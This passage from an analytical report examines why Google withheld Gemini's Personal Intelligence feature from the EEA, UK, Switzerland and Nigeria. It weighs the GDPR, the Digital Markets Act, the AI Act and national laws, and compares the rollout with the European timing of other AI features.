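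The link with training is a bigger problem. Under Article 7, consent is suspect if a company makes users agree to processing that the service doesn't need. Personal Intelligence works only with Keep Activity on, which also lets Google train on the chats. Gemini doesn't need to train on last year's hotel booking to find this year's hotel. A regulator could reasonably object to this, which supplies the detail missing from nnewstech's consent theory. But the objection applies only if Google relies on consent for the training. If Google relied on legitimate interests, it would face a balancing test instead.

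### Training, advertising and wrong guesses

Article 5 lets a company collect data only for specified purposes and bars it from reusing the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Google received the sister's email so that Gmail could deliver it. Planning a holiday and training a model are both new purposes.

If nobody has consented to the new purpose, Article 6(4) requires the company to consider the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. Holiday planning does fairly well, at least for the user's own bookings. Training does worse because it has little to do with delivering mail, people expect their correspondence to stay private, and some of that correspondence concerns their health. In Google's favour, it says it filters or obscures personal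 data before training, and it trains on excerpts, not whole inboxes.

Advertising would be even harder to justify as a compatible use. Sattelberg (2026) reported in 9to5Google's *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that an October 2026 change to Google's privacy policy suggested it would use Gmail and Photos data for personalised ads if Personal Intelligence was on. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's statement that month that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, since that statement covered only chats. The change came six months after the April launch, so it can't explain the exclusion unless Google was already planning it. But it would make a European launch harder now, because a user who agreed to let Google use their data to plan holidays hasn't thereby agreed to its use for targeting hotel ads.

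Article 5 also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to correct errors without delay. Gemini's admitted mistakes, such as missing a divorce or forgetting a correction, bear on both duties. The Irish regulator has raised this kind of problem with AI companies in general. Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission* quotes its officials as saying that companies must address the risk of models giving incorrect personal data and show that people can have their data erased. A regulator is unlikely to care much about an error involving steak but might care about one involving a marriage.

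### Other people's illnesses

The clinic's reminder and the sister's message fall under Article 9, which covers especially sensitive data. The article prohibits processing data that reveals matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*. The exceptions include explicit consent but not a company's legitimate interests.

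Article 9 still covers the data despite Gemini's guardrail against unprompted assumptions about health. Korff (2024), in a note on the Court of Justice's case law, explains that data counts as sensitive if someone could learn sensitive information from it, such as a person's health condition. This applies even if the company wasn't looking for that information, and even if the information is wrong. If Gemini wrongly concluded from the sister's email that the user herself had cancer, Google would still have processed health data.

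Photos raise a similar issue, because Google required American users to turn on Face Groups to connect their photos. Article 9 covers biometric data, such as facial images that have undergone technical processing, when the purpose is to identify a particular person. Sorting a photo library by face meets that description or comes close to it, and the faces include those of friends and other people's children.

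The user can explicitly consent to the use of data about her own health and face, and as a parent she can probably consent for her son. She can't consent for her sister, who has never opened Gemini's settings and may not know the feature exists. Google could rely on legitimate interests to process the sister's ordinary data, such as her travel dates, but it would need an exception under Article 9 to process data about her chemotherapy, and none of the exceptions fits well.

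The strict reading of the GDPR, which forbids Gemini to process that email, is too broad because it would also forbid Gmail's spam filter and search box. Both process emails about illness without the senders' consent, and Google runs both in Europe. The Court of Justice has also softened the rule for Google before. In a 2019 case about its search engine, the court held that Google had to deal with sensitive data in its results when someone asked for its removal, but did not have to check every page in advance.

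So Google could argue that Gemini is a better search box. A regulator could reply that a search box returns the sister's email when the user looks for it, while Gemini may find it unprompted, combine it with photos and infer something about her. Under the GDPR, that is profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates things like a person's health, interests or movements. I doubt either side would be sure of winning. That uncertainty alone might well lead a company to hold back a product it would have to defend before regulators.

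Official guidance didn't remove the uncertainty. The EDPB (2024), the board of European data-protection regulators, issued an opinion on AI models at the Irish regulator's request. It covered when a model is anonymous, when companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and deploy one, and what follows if they trained it unlawfully. The board expressly excluded sensitive data, reuse of data for new purposes and impact assessments, which are the issues where access to an inbox creates the most legal difficulty.

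### The impact assessment and the Irish regulator

Article 35 requires a company to assess the risks in writing before it starts any processing that is likely to endanger people's rights, especially if it uses new technology. Large-scale use of sensitive data always requires this assessment. An assistant that searches millions of inboxes would almost certainly need one.

Google has enough lawyers to prepare a data protection impact assessment, but it had particular reason to take the requirement seriously. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google had been required to carry out such an assessment, and had done so, before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, an earlier language model. Launching Personal Intelligence without an assessment would have invited a second inquiry.

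If an assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before starting. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend that by six. By 28 November, Europe had been waiting for Personal Intelligence for more than 32 weeks. A formal consultation therefore can't easily explain the whole delay, although the deadline is paused while the regulator waits for information it has requested.

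Informal talks with regulators have no deadline. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the supervision of Google across the EEA because Google's European headquarters are in Dublin, though other national regulators can influence its decisions through the EDPB. The DPC can change what Google launches. Dale Sunderland, then one of its two commissioners, told reporters that Google had agreed to delay and change Gemini after consulting the DPC, according to Echo Live. Business Post's *How the Irish data protection watchdog made Google change its AI chatbot* reported that the regulator had delayed the EU launch of Gemini's predecessor, Bard, in 2023 and later made further recommendations. The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) described two years of intensive contact with AI companies, some of which added safeguards before launching in the EU.

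This makes the review theory more plausible than it looked when corsummit and nnewstech proposed it without naming a regulator, but it isn't evidence of a review of Personal Intelligence. The DPC doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the feature, and its earlier statements concern the chatbot itself or model training.

The DPC also has no authority in Britain or Switzerland, so its objection couldn't by itself have kept the feature out of either country. In Britain, Google answers to the Information Commissioner's Office, which a 2025 act replaces with an Information Commission. In Switzerland, it answers to the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, who said in 2023 that existing Swiss law applies directly to AI. Google therefore couldn't treat the lack of a special Swiss AI statute as a gap in the law.

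### Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so most of the analysis of the Parisian's request would apply to a Londoner's. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18 UK GDPR* has the household exemption in the same words as the EU version, including the part that keeps Google subject to the rules.

Parliament amended the UK version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act lets organisations skip the balancing test for a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. It also sets out when they can reuse data for a new purpose, and relaxes the rules on automated decisions. These changes made British law a little easier for Google, but not on the points that matter most here. Planning a holiday isn't on the list of purposes that skip the test, and Google still needs an Article 9 exception to read the sister's medical news.

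Swiss law, unlike the GDPR, doesn't generally require a private company to have a legal basis for processing personal data. The company needs a justification, such as consent or an overriding interest, if it breaks the law's principles (for example, by using data for a purpose people couldn't have recognised), goes against someone's express wishes, or passes sensitive data to a third party. Google might still need a justification for processing the sister's email, but Swiss law has no general ban like the one in Article 9.

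Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 is closer to the GDPR than Switzerland's law is.

| | EEA | UK | Switzerland | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Always needed | Always needed | Needed mainly when processing breaks a principle or someone objects | Always needed |
| Sensitive data | Prohibited without an exception | Prohibited without an exception | No general ban, but any consent must be explicit | Prohibited without an exception |
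| Impact assessment | Required for high risk | Required for high risk | Required for high risk | Required for high risk |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | 250,000 francs, on individuals | 10 million naira or 2% of annual revenue |

Nigeria also has a GDPR-like privacy law, but that explains little about why it was left out. Brazil and Kenya have privacy laws modelled partly on the GDPR too, and neither is on any published list of exceptions. Nigeria may have been left out for an unrelated reason, or the entry on Google's page may be out of date.

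### If the feature is optional, what is the problem?

The obvious objection to the privacy explanation is that nobody has to use Personal Intelligence, and European law generally approves of asking people first.

The objection holds for much of the user's own data. Google would need more specific switches, a separate choice about training, and an explicit question about sensitive data, and a company of its size could make those changes in seven months. But the objection doesn't hold for the sister's data, because the user's consent doesn't cover her. If privacy law stopped Google, the obstacle was more likely other people's data than the consent screen.

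Memories makes this harder to believe, though. Google launched it in Europe switched on by default. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, so Google must be relying on some other legal basis for most of that processing. Google also knew that such defaults attract criticism. According to PPC Land, privacy advocates in Germany and elsewhere in Europe questioned in July 2025 whether Gemini's automatic access to phone and messaging apps on Android met the GDPR's rules on legal basis.

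Past chats also contain sensitive data. People ask chatbots about their symptoms, their marriages and their relatives' illnesses. The Parisian might well have typed "my sister is having chemo, where can we go that's restful?" into Gemini in June, and Memories could then use it in August. Article 9 applies to that message as it does to the sister's email, but Google went ahead with Memories anyway.

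Past chats differ from an inbox in that the Parisian chose to tell Gemini about her sister, whereas her sister wrote the email to one person. An inbox also holds years of messages from hundreds of people, and a photo library holds their faces. Past chats are a much smaller collection, which people built up knowing that Gemini would read it. I think this is a fair reply, but the difference is one of degree. It supports the view that Google decided that using an inbox carried too much legal risk, but not the view that the GDPR clearly prohibits using an inbox and allows using past chats.

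### Japan, Canada and Serbia

Other countries with serious privacy laws received Personal Intelligence. Japan is not on any published list of excluded countries, and WiFi HiFi's *Personal Intelligence for Gemini Launches in Canada* reports the Canadian launch and describes the same terms as in the United States. Canada's federal law requires meaningful consent, and Japan's generally requires consent before a company acquires sensitive data. The European Commission has recognised that both countries protect personal data adequately, though for Canada this applies only where the federal law covers private companies.

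One answer is that a country's privacy law can be adequate without being identical to the GDPR. Neither country has quite the GDPR's combination of requiring a legal basis for all processing of personal data and banning the processing of sensitive data.

That answer doesn't work for Serbia, which Google didn't exclude either. Serbia hopes to join the EU, and its 2018 data-protection act follows the GDPR closely, in places almost word for word. A Serbian version of the sister's email would raise the same questions under nearly the same articles. If the text of the law had been the deciding factor, Google should have excluded Serbia too.

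Serbia lacks the GDPR's penalties. Fines under the Serbian act stop at around €17,000, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company comes to many billions of dollars. Canada's federal privacy law also has low maximum fines. A privacy explanation therefore works better if it rests more on what a mistake would cost Google and who would pursue it than on the wording of any article.

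Fear of large fines explains the exclusion of the EEA and Britain well, but it fits Quebec and Switzerland less well. Quebec has its own privacy law, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, yet no list mentions an exception for Quebec. Switzerland's fines are small and fall on individuals, yet Google left it out. The simplest explanation is that Google handles the EEA, Britain and Switzerland as one region, as it did in its footnote of 26 March, and didn't consider Swiss law separately.

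### The EU's proposed changes for AI

The EU may soon make Google's position easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show that they needed the data and pass a balancing test, and people would get an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The package would also create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in AI development and operation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

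The important word for Personal Intelligence is "operation", because it would cover Gemini reading an email to answer a question as well as training on it. The Article 9 exception may help less. Digital Watch says it applies where removing the sensitive data isn't feasible, and a regulator might say that Google can have Gemini skip the sister's message.

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states had at first rejected Article 88c in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026, the day after Google's international launch. On 21 October, they agreed on a common position that restored a version of the AI clause. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced this position as a simplification of data-protection rules.

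Accounts of that version differ. noyb's *AI*, a statement from the privacy campaign group founded by Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that the clause would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", with no safeguards beyond those already in the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, a report for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the changes more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground for AI training data and adding safeguards for sensitive data. White also reports that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. If noyb is right about how broad the clause is, Google would gain a lot. But noyb campaigns against the change, and its reading is the most alarming one available.

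None of this is law yet. Talks between the EU's institutions can't start until the European Parliament has a position. *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. Google may be waiting for the outcome, though nothing it has published suggests so. The reform wouldn't change British or Swiss law. The Commission's draft also makes an exception where another EU law explicitly requires consent, as the DMA does when a gatekeeper combines personal data from its main services.

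## What EU competition law and the AI Act ask, and where they apply

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is more relevant to Personal Intelligence than the AI Act is, because one of its rules covers combining data from different services. But that rule only requires users' consent, which Google has been asking Europeans for since 2024. A second DMA rule, on opening Android to rival assistants, is a more plausible reason for Google to hold the feature back, though it barely affects Gemini in a web browser. Neither rule applies in Britain, Switzerland or Nigeria.

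### Combining data, app by app

The DMA's duties apply to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, for the particular "core platform services" it names. Article 5(2), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 5 DMA*, bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of those services with data from any of its other services. Zolna (2025) explains in *The Law and Economics of Art. 5(2) DMA* that the ban doesn't apply if the gatekeeper has given users a specific choice and they have consented. Zolna gives the example of Meta, which can use combined data to strengthen its other products as well as its leading platforms. Google raises the same concern because Gemini could draw on years of Search and YouTube history that a rival such as ChatGPT doesn't have.

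Google's designated services are Search, YouTube, Maps, Play, Chrome, Shopping, Android and its advertising services, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Gmail, Photos and Gemini aren't on the list. Gmail was large enough to qualify, but in 2023 the Commission accepted Google's argument that it wasn't an important gateway between businesses and consumers, according to the announcement reproduced in *Digital Markets Act* by the Flemish business agency VLAIO. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists later changes for Apple, Booking and Meta, but none for Google.

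Suppose the Parisian from the earlier examples asks Gemini to plan her family's holiday. Gemini finds last year's hotel in Gmail and pictures of the children kayaking in Photos, and suggests a campsite by a river. Gemini, Gmail and Photos aren't designated services, so Article 5(2) doesn't cover that combination. Google needs her consent under the DMA if Gemini also uses the kayaking videos she watched on YouTube, her searches for campsites, the places she saved in Maps or the tents she looked at in Google Shopping.

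The rule also applies in the other direction, when a designated service uses data from another service, and this complicates even the simple case. Gemini often consults Google Search to answer a question. If it searched for a date and a town from her inbox, a regulator could argue that Google was using Gmail data in Search, a designated service. The argument is stronger for AI Mode, because it is part of Search.

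Still, a version of Personal Intelligence limited to Gmail and Photos would have avoided most of Article 5(2). Google had already built a similar version for AI Mode, and it connected only those two apps when it launched in January. Google could have offered Europeans the same two in the Gemini app and added YouTube and Search later. It didn't, which suggests that the data-combination rule wasn't the main obstacle.

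### The choice Google already offers

Google began asking EU users for this consent in early 2024, shortly before its DMA duties took effect. Users can link all, some or none of seven services: Search, YouTube, Maps, Play, Chrome, Shopping and Google's ad services. Someone who unlinks Search and Maps can still use both but loses some conveniences. For example, a restaurant booking made through Search may not appear in Maps.

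Personal Intelligence doesn't fit that system well. In March, Gemini had a single "Search services" switch that included Maps and Shopping, whereas EU users choose separately whether to link each one. Google would also have to decide what happens when someone who unlinked YouTube in 2024 turns on the YouTube switch in Gemini. After a user refuses consent, the DMA lets a gatekeeper ask again for the same purpose only once a year, and it isn't clear whether holiday planning is the same purpose as personalised content in general.

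The DMA is stricter than the GDPR in that Google can't rely on a contract or on legitimate interests under Article 5(2), so consent is in practice the only option. The maximum DMA fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this article over the choice it gave Facebook and Instagram users between paying and agreeing to have their data combined.

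Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in 2024 into whether Google's request to link services was misleading, and closed it the next year after Google promised changes. Official guidance on how the DMA and the GDPR apply together was still a draft in July 2026. So Google had some reason to be careful about the wording of a new consent screen, but it had faced the same uncertainty since 2024 and had kept its linked services running.

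### Germany's extra commitments

Germany goes further than the DMA, with a national law for digital companies of major importance across markets. In October 2023, its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, used that law to obtain commitments from Google. Google agreed to give users a choice before combining data from more than 25 services that the Commission hadn't designated under the DMA, including Gmail, Contacts and Google Assistant.

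For a user in Munich, these commitments cover much of what the DMA does not. Google must offer her a real choice before it combines her Gmail data with data from its other services, even if YouTube and Search are not involved. Gemini was a new product called Bard when Google made the commitments, but its own status under them hardly matters when the data comes from a service they cover.

The commitments could have slowed a German launch or lengthened the consent screens. But they don't forbid Personal Intelligence in Germany, and Google's existing opt-in already did much of what the Bundeskartellamt wanted. The commitments don't apply in France, so they can't be why Google left it out.

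### The Android case

Under the DMA's other relevant duty, in Article 6(7), Google must give competitors free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. For instance, if a user can wake Gemini by voice while the phone is locked, a rival assistant should be able to offer the same.

On 27 January, thirteen days after Personal Intelligence launched in the US, the European Commission (2026) opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants. It sent Google draft measures on 27 April, thirteen days after the international launch. Google could expect this timetable, because the Commission has three months to send its preliminary findings and six to reach a decision, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026).

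The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 Android features that Google must open to rival AI services, free of charge and on other manufacturers' Android devices as well as its own. Several resemble parts of Personal Intelligence:

- Rivals get access to data that apps store on the phone, if the app and the user have chosen to share it.
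- With the user's consent, rivals can use what is on the screen and signals such as location to make suggestions without being asked. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that shows a flight number from the user's email when their partner asks about the flight.
- Rivals can carry out tasks inside other apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Google Photos isn't among the apps named.

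Google has until 1 August 2027 to open these features, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. For five sensitive features, including the three above, Google may require rivals to meet privacy and security conditions. It must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and start accepting applications on 1 May. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the April draft set earlier deadlines and gave Google less control over which rivals get access.

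Google didn't agree to these terms. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the decision is binding and that Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul it. Google argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The appeal doesn't automatically suspend the deadlines.

The case gives Google a motive to withhold features from Europe. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must make it available to rivals at the same time as to its own services on the phone. Google can comply by building secure access for everyone or by withholding the function from Gemini in the EU. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), a post on a long-running technology blog, argues that withdrawing Gemini's integration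 would be the easiest way to comply, and compares this with Apple's decision to keep its new Siri out of the EU.

The headline of that post is wrong about the law. In June the Commission had issued only a draft, and proceedings of this kind neither decide whether a company has broken the DMA nor lead to a fine. But the post's point about incentives doesn't depend on that mistake. Article 6(7) had applied to Android since March 2024, so Google could reasonably worry in April 2026 about adding another privilege for Gemini while the Commission was examining the existing ones.

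The dates make this a weaker explanation. Google had more than fifteen months between the April launch and the main deadline, and it kept Gemini on European Android phones throughout. The Commission says Gemini already has deep access to the system. If Google had been acting out of fear of this case, it would be a little odd for it to keep those integrations and hold back a feature that depends much less on the phone.

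### Personal Intelligence on the web

Personal Intelligence works in a web browser and on iPhones as well as on Android. Its use on a Windows laptop would be hard to describe as an Android feature, because Gemini searches the user's inbox on Google's servers without using Android.

The April draft came closer to covering Personal Intelligence. One measure would have let other companies find and process data from Google services provided with Android, in a way "equally effective" to Gemini's. ITIF, an American technology think tank that opposed the measures, quotes the Commission's summary as covering the features that connect Google's AI services with its other apps (ITIF, 2026). Read broadly, the measure could have required Google to give ChatGPT the kind of access to Gmail and YouTube that Gemini has through Personal Intelligence.

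Apple (2026) objected to that reading in its response to the consultation. It noted that Article 6(7) covers features "accessed or controlled via" the operating system, and argued that this excludes a link between Gemini and a Google app that runs entirely in the cloud. Apple has an interest in the outcome, since it fears the Commission will apply the same reasoning to iPhones. But its argument follows the article's wording fairly closely, and the final decision seems closer to Apple's reading. The Commission now says that Google will make its apps available through integration channels at the level of the operating system.

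Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features, while the Commission counts 11. Wolters Kluwer treats access to Google's own apps as a separate feature that was kept under a new name. The Commission's description puts those apps under the feature for carrying out tasks on the device, which would explain the difference.

So the decision could affect Personal Intelligence on Android phones, if Gemini uses Android to access the data, but it probably doesn't affect the feature on the web. Google could have launched only the web version in Europe, but that would have been awkward to explain to customers and perhaps not worth the trouble while the scope of the measures was unsettled. Google had less reason to wait after the Commission published the narrower version in July, but it still hadn't launched by 28 November.

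### The AI Act

nnewstech and Delphi Digital both blamed the AI Act for the exclusion. The act came into force in stages, and few of the stages that had arrived by April 2026 have much to do with an assistant that reads email.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Gemini 3 came out after that date, so Google had to meet these duties. But they concern the model, and connecting a user's inbox to Gemini doesn't by itself create a new model.

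Two other parts of the act had applied since February 2025. One requires companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they work with. The other bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. The ban most relevant to Personal Intelligence covers systems that sort people by their faces or other biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Face Groups identifies people without inferring such traits, and nothing in Google's description of Personal Intelligence involves Gemini inferring them from faces.

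The AI Act's most obvious duty for a chatbot provider is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. That duty wasn't due to apply until August 2026, and people who open the Gemini app already know that they are using an AI.

The act's heaviest duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Personal Intelligence profiles people, and the act treats profiling as a reason to keep a system in the high-risk category. But that rule applies only in the areas the act lists, which don't include planning a family holiday. The duties were also due in August 2026 at the earliest, so they weren't in force at the April launch. The Commission had proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and the EU's institutions were still negotiating over that in April.

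A weaker version of the AI Act theory is harder to dismiss. Apple complained that the draft Android measures could stop Google from adding safeguards the AI Act requires. If Apple is right, Google's lawyers had to consider how several laws interact, which is close to Delphi Digital's argument about the cost of complying with all of them. Even then, the AI Act would be adding to a problem the DMA had created.

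### Britain's competition rules

Britain has its own regime for the largest digital companies but no automatic rule like Article 5(2). The Competition and Markets Authority designates a company for a particular activity and then decides which requirements to impose. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search. It included AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant, saying it would keep that under review. Later that month it designated Google's mobile platform, which includes Android.

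The two designations let the authority impose rules on Google later, but neither by itself stopped Gemini from using a British user's inbox. The prospect of such rules could make Google more cautious, though it is a weaker reason to withhold the feature than the duties already in force in the EU.

### Which laws apply in which markets

The DMA applies to services offered to users in the EU, under Article 1 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Its text is marked as relevant to the EEA, but it binds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway only after they and the EU have added it to the EEA agreement. The AI Act must also be added to the agreement before it binds them. Digital Policy Alert lists only the 27 EU members as covered by the Android decision.

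| Law | EEA | Switzerland | UK | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | GDPR | Own law, less strict on sensitive data | UK GDPR | Own law, similar to the GDPR |
| DMA: combining data | EU members; other three unconfirmed | No | No | No |
| DMA: access to Android | EU members; other three unconfirmed | No | No | No |
| German commitments | Germany only | No | No | No |
| AI Act | EU members; other three unconfirmed | No | No | No |
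| UK digital markets rules | No | No | Yes, but Gemini assistant not designated | No |

Only privacy law appears in every column. The DMA and the AI Act can't by themselves explain why Google left out Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, and they may not explain why it left out Norway.

EU competition law and the AI Act could still matter indirectly in the UK and Switzerland if Google releases products to the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as a single region, as its March footnote suggested. A separate British or Swiss version would need its own settings, help pages and testing, so a problem with EU law could keep the feature out of all 32 countries.

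Other evidence suggests the same. Google's terms for developers who build on Gemini have set special conditions for the three together, and its "EU user consent policy" for advertising also covers Britain and Switzerland. In July, Google expanded Gemini Spark, the agent it later renamed Tasks, to more than 160 countries and again left out all three (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). Google gave no reason that time either.

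But Constantin notes that new voice tools, an image editor and an app builder for spreadsheets did reach European subscribers. Convenience may explain why the UK has to wait with the EU, but it doesn't explain why Google chose to delay Personal Intelligence and Spark. It is also a more convincing reason for leaving out Switzerland, with about nine million people, than the UK, with nearly seventy million. An explanation based on privacy law depends less on convenience, at least for the UK.

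Nigeria doesn't fit the regional explanation. Google left it out of Spark too, which makes it less likely that Nigeria is on the Personal Intelligence page only because someone forgot to remove it. Nigerian regulators have also been unusually active. In 2024 the country's competition and consumer authority fined Meta $220 million, partly for sharing WhatsApp users' data without their consent. That could make Google wary of launching a product there that combines data from several services, but Google hasn't said so, and a fine on Meta is weak evidence of Google's reasons.

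## How other AI features reached Europe

Few other AI features have been delayed in Europe as long as Personal Intelligence. When Google, Apple and OpenAI held a feature back from the EU and later released it there, the delay was usually one to five months. Personal Intelligence had still not reached Europe by 28 November 2026, more than ten months after its American launch. Google's other long delays mostly involve features that use a person's account data or act on their behalf.

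The table counts days from the first public launch anywhere. For a feature that hasn't arrived, "so far" means up to the last date a source confirms it was missing.

| Feature | First launch | Markets skipped | Arrival in the UK | Arrival in the EU | Delay in days | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini mobile app | 8 February 2024 | EEA, Switzerland, UK | 5 June 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 118 | None |
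| Gemini in Google Messages | 14 May 2024 | Not listed | 25 July 2024 | 25 July 2024 | 72 | None |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | EU, mainland China | 28 October 2024, in US English | 31 March 2025 | UK 0, EU 154 | DMA |
| Gemini personalised from Search history | 13 March 2025 | EEA, Switzerland, UK | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | 625 so far | None |
| ChatGPT's memory of past chats | 10 April 2025 | EEA, Switzerland, UK | May 2025 | May 2025 | About 30 | Reviews under local rules |
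| Gemini in Chrome | 21 May 2025 | All but the US at first | 14 July 2026 | No confirmed date | UK 419 | None |
| Personal Intelligence | 14 January 2026 | EEA, Switzerland, UK, Nigeria | Not by 28 November 2026 | Not by 28 November 2026 | 318 so far | None |
| Gemini Spark, later Tasks | 19 May 2026 | EEA, Switzerland, UK, Nigeria | Not by 3 December 2026 | Not by 5 December 2026 | About 200 so far | None |
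| Apple's rebuilt Siri | With iOS 27, 2026 | EU | Not confirmed | Not with iOS 27 | Not known | DMA |

The count for Search-history personalisation treats Personal Intelligence as its continuation, since that is the form in which Google now offers it.

The completed waits understate Europe's delays because they leave out features that have not arrived. Personal Intelligence, Spark and the Search-history feature have each been missing from the EU for longer than any completed EU wait in the table.

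### What Google launches in Europe on time

The table also can't show how common delays are, since it includes only features that came late. Google's release log for the Gemini app gives a rough idea. It has 17 entries from January to July 2026, and Google described eight of them as global. Those eight include three new models and the Mac app, which came out the day after the Personal Intelligence rollout that left out Europe. Four others launched only in the US at first: Personal Intelligence, the new version of Gemini in Chrome, Spark and Daily Brief.

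Judging by the log, Google tends to release a new model everywhere at once but hold back features that work with someone's mail, browser or history. This pattern is fairly clear, although the log isn't fully reliable here because it omits Europe's exclusion from the import tools.

Some features that access an inbox did not have to wait, though. In April 2024 Google extended Gemini's Gmail look-ups to more than 40 languages, including German, which suggests they were available in at least one of Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In those look-ups, the user asks for something specific.

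Gemini for Home, the voice assistant for Google's smart speakers, is better evidence that Google doesn't simply avoid Europe. In April 2026, the month of the Personal Intelligence expansion, Google took it beyond North America to 16 more countries. Thirteen of them were European, including the UK and Switzerland, according to Android Central's *Gemini for Home is finally expanding to more countries*. The list includes Austria but not Germany, so language probably wasn't the reason Germany was left out. Google's commitments to the German competition authority cover Google Assistant, which Gemini for Home replaces, but that may be a coincidence.

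Other places have also waited for Google's AI products. Canadians couldn't use Gemini on the web until 8 February 2024, almost seven months after its predecessor, Bard, had reached all 27 EU countries. When Google launched the Gemini mobile app the same day, it named only the UK, Switzerland, the EEA and "associated territories" as exceptions. But India, Türkiye, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka got the app on 18 June, 13 days after Europe.

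Google did not say why Europe had to wait for the app. Android Central's *Google's Gemini app finally expands to the UK and EU* called regulation the likely cause, but this was the reporter's inference. Google's talks with the Irish regulator lend that inference some support, but they can't explain the delay in the UK.

### The Search-history experiment of 2025

The closest precedent for Personal Intelligence is an experiment from 13 months before the April expansion. *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) announced that Gemini could use a person's past Google searches to answer questions such as where to go on holiday. Citron said Google would add Photos and YouTube in the coming months. The experiment was open to free users in most of the world, but a footnote excluded the EEA, Switzerland and the UK.

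This feature was also opt-in. Users had to choose "Personalization (experimental)" from a menu, agree to connect their Search history and have Web & App Activity turned on. They could disconnect their history at any time from a banner. So Google had already withheld a similar opt-in feature from Europe well before it built the version that reads email.

This counts against the theory that other people's data was the main obstacle. A search history can be very sensitive, but it is mostly about the person who did the searching. If the Parisian had looked up chemotherapy for her sister, Google would hold a record of her query, not her sister's private message. She could also have explicitly consented to the use of searches about her own health. One reply is that Google planned to add Photos within months and saw little point in launching a feature in Europe that it couldn't extend there.

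The experiment also weakens the Android theory, because the Commission opened its case about AI assistants on Android in January 2026, ten months after this exclusion. The DMA's rule on combining data fits better, because Search is a core platform service and Gemini would have used its data directly. But that rule doesn't apply in Switzerland or the UK, both listed in the footnote.

### Britain and Gemini in Chrome

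Gemini in Chrome puts the assistant in a panel beside the web page. Google first offered it to paying subscribers in the US on 21 May 2025 and released a much larger version there in January 2026. *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K* (Dsilva, 2026) announced the launch for British desktop users on 14 July, with iPhones to follow a month later. The desktop launch came 419 days after the first American release and 167 days after the January version. In *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*, Gangwar (2026) also reported the British launch and tested the feature by comparing gaming laptops across several open tabs.

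By then, Google had brought Gemini in Chrome to much of the rest of the world. Google's *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in Asia Pacific* lists Australia, Japan and South Korea among seven Asia-Pacific markets. The Star's *Google keeps expanding Gemini in Chrome* (2026) adds Canada, India, New Zealand, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Neither list includes the EU, which has no confirmed launch date.

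The Star attributes Britain's wait to "months of regulatory delays", but it names no regulator and quotes nobody about the delays. Dsilva gives no reason for the wait. The paper's explanation may be right, but it is no better sourced than the theories about why Personal Intelligence left out Europe and the UK.

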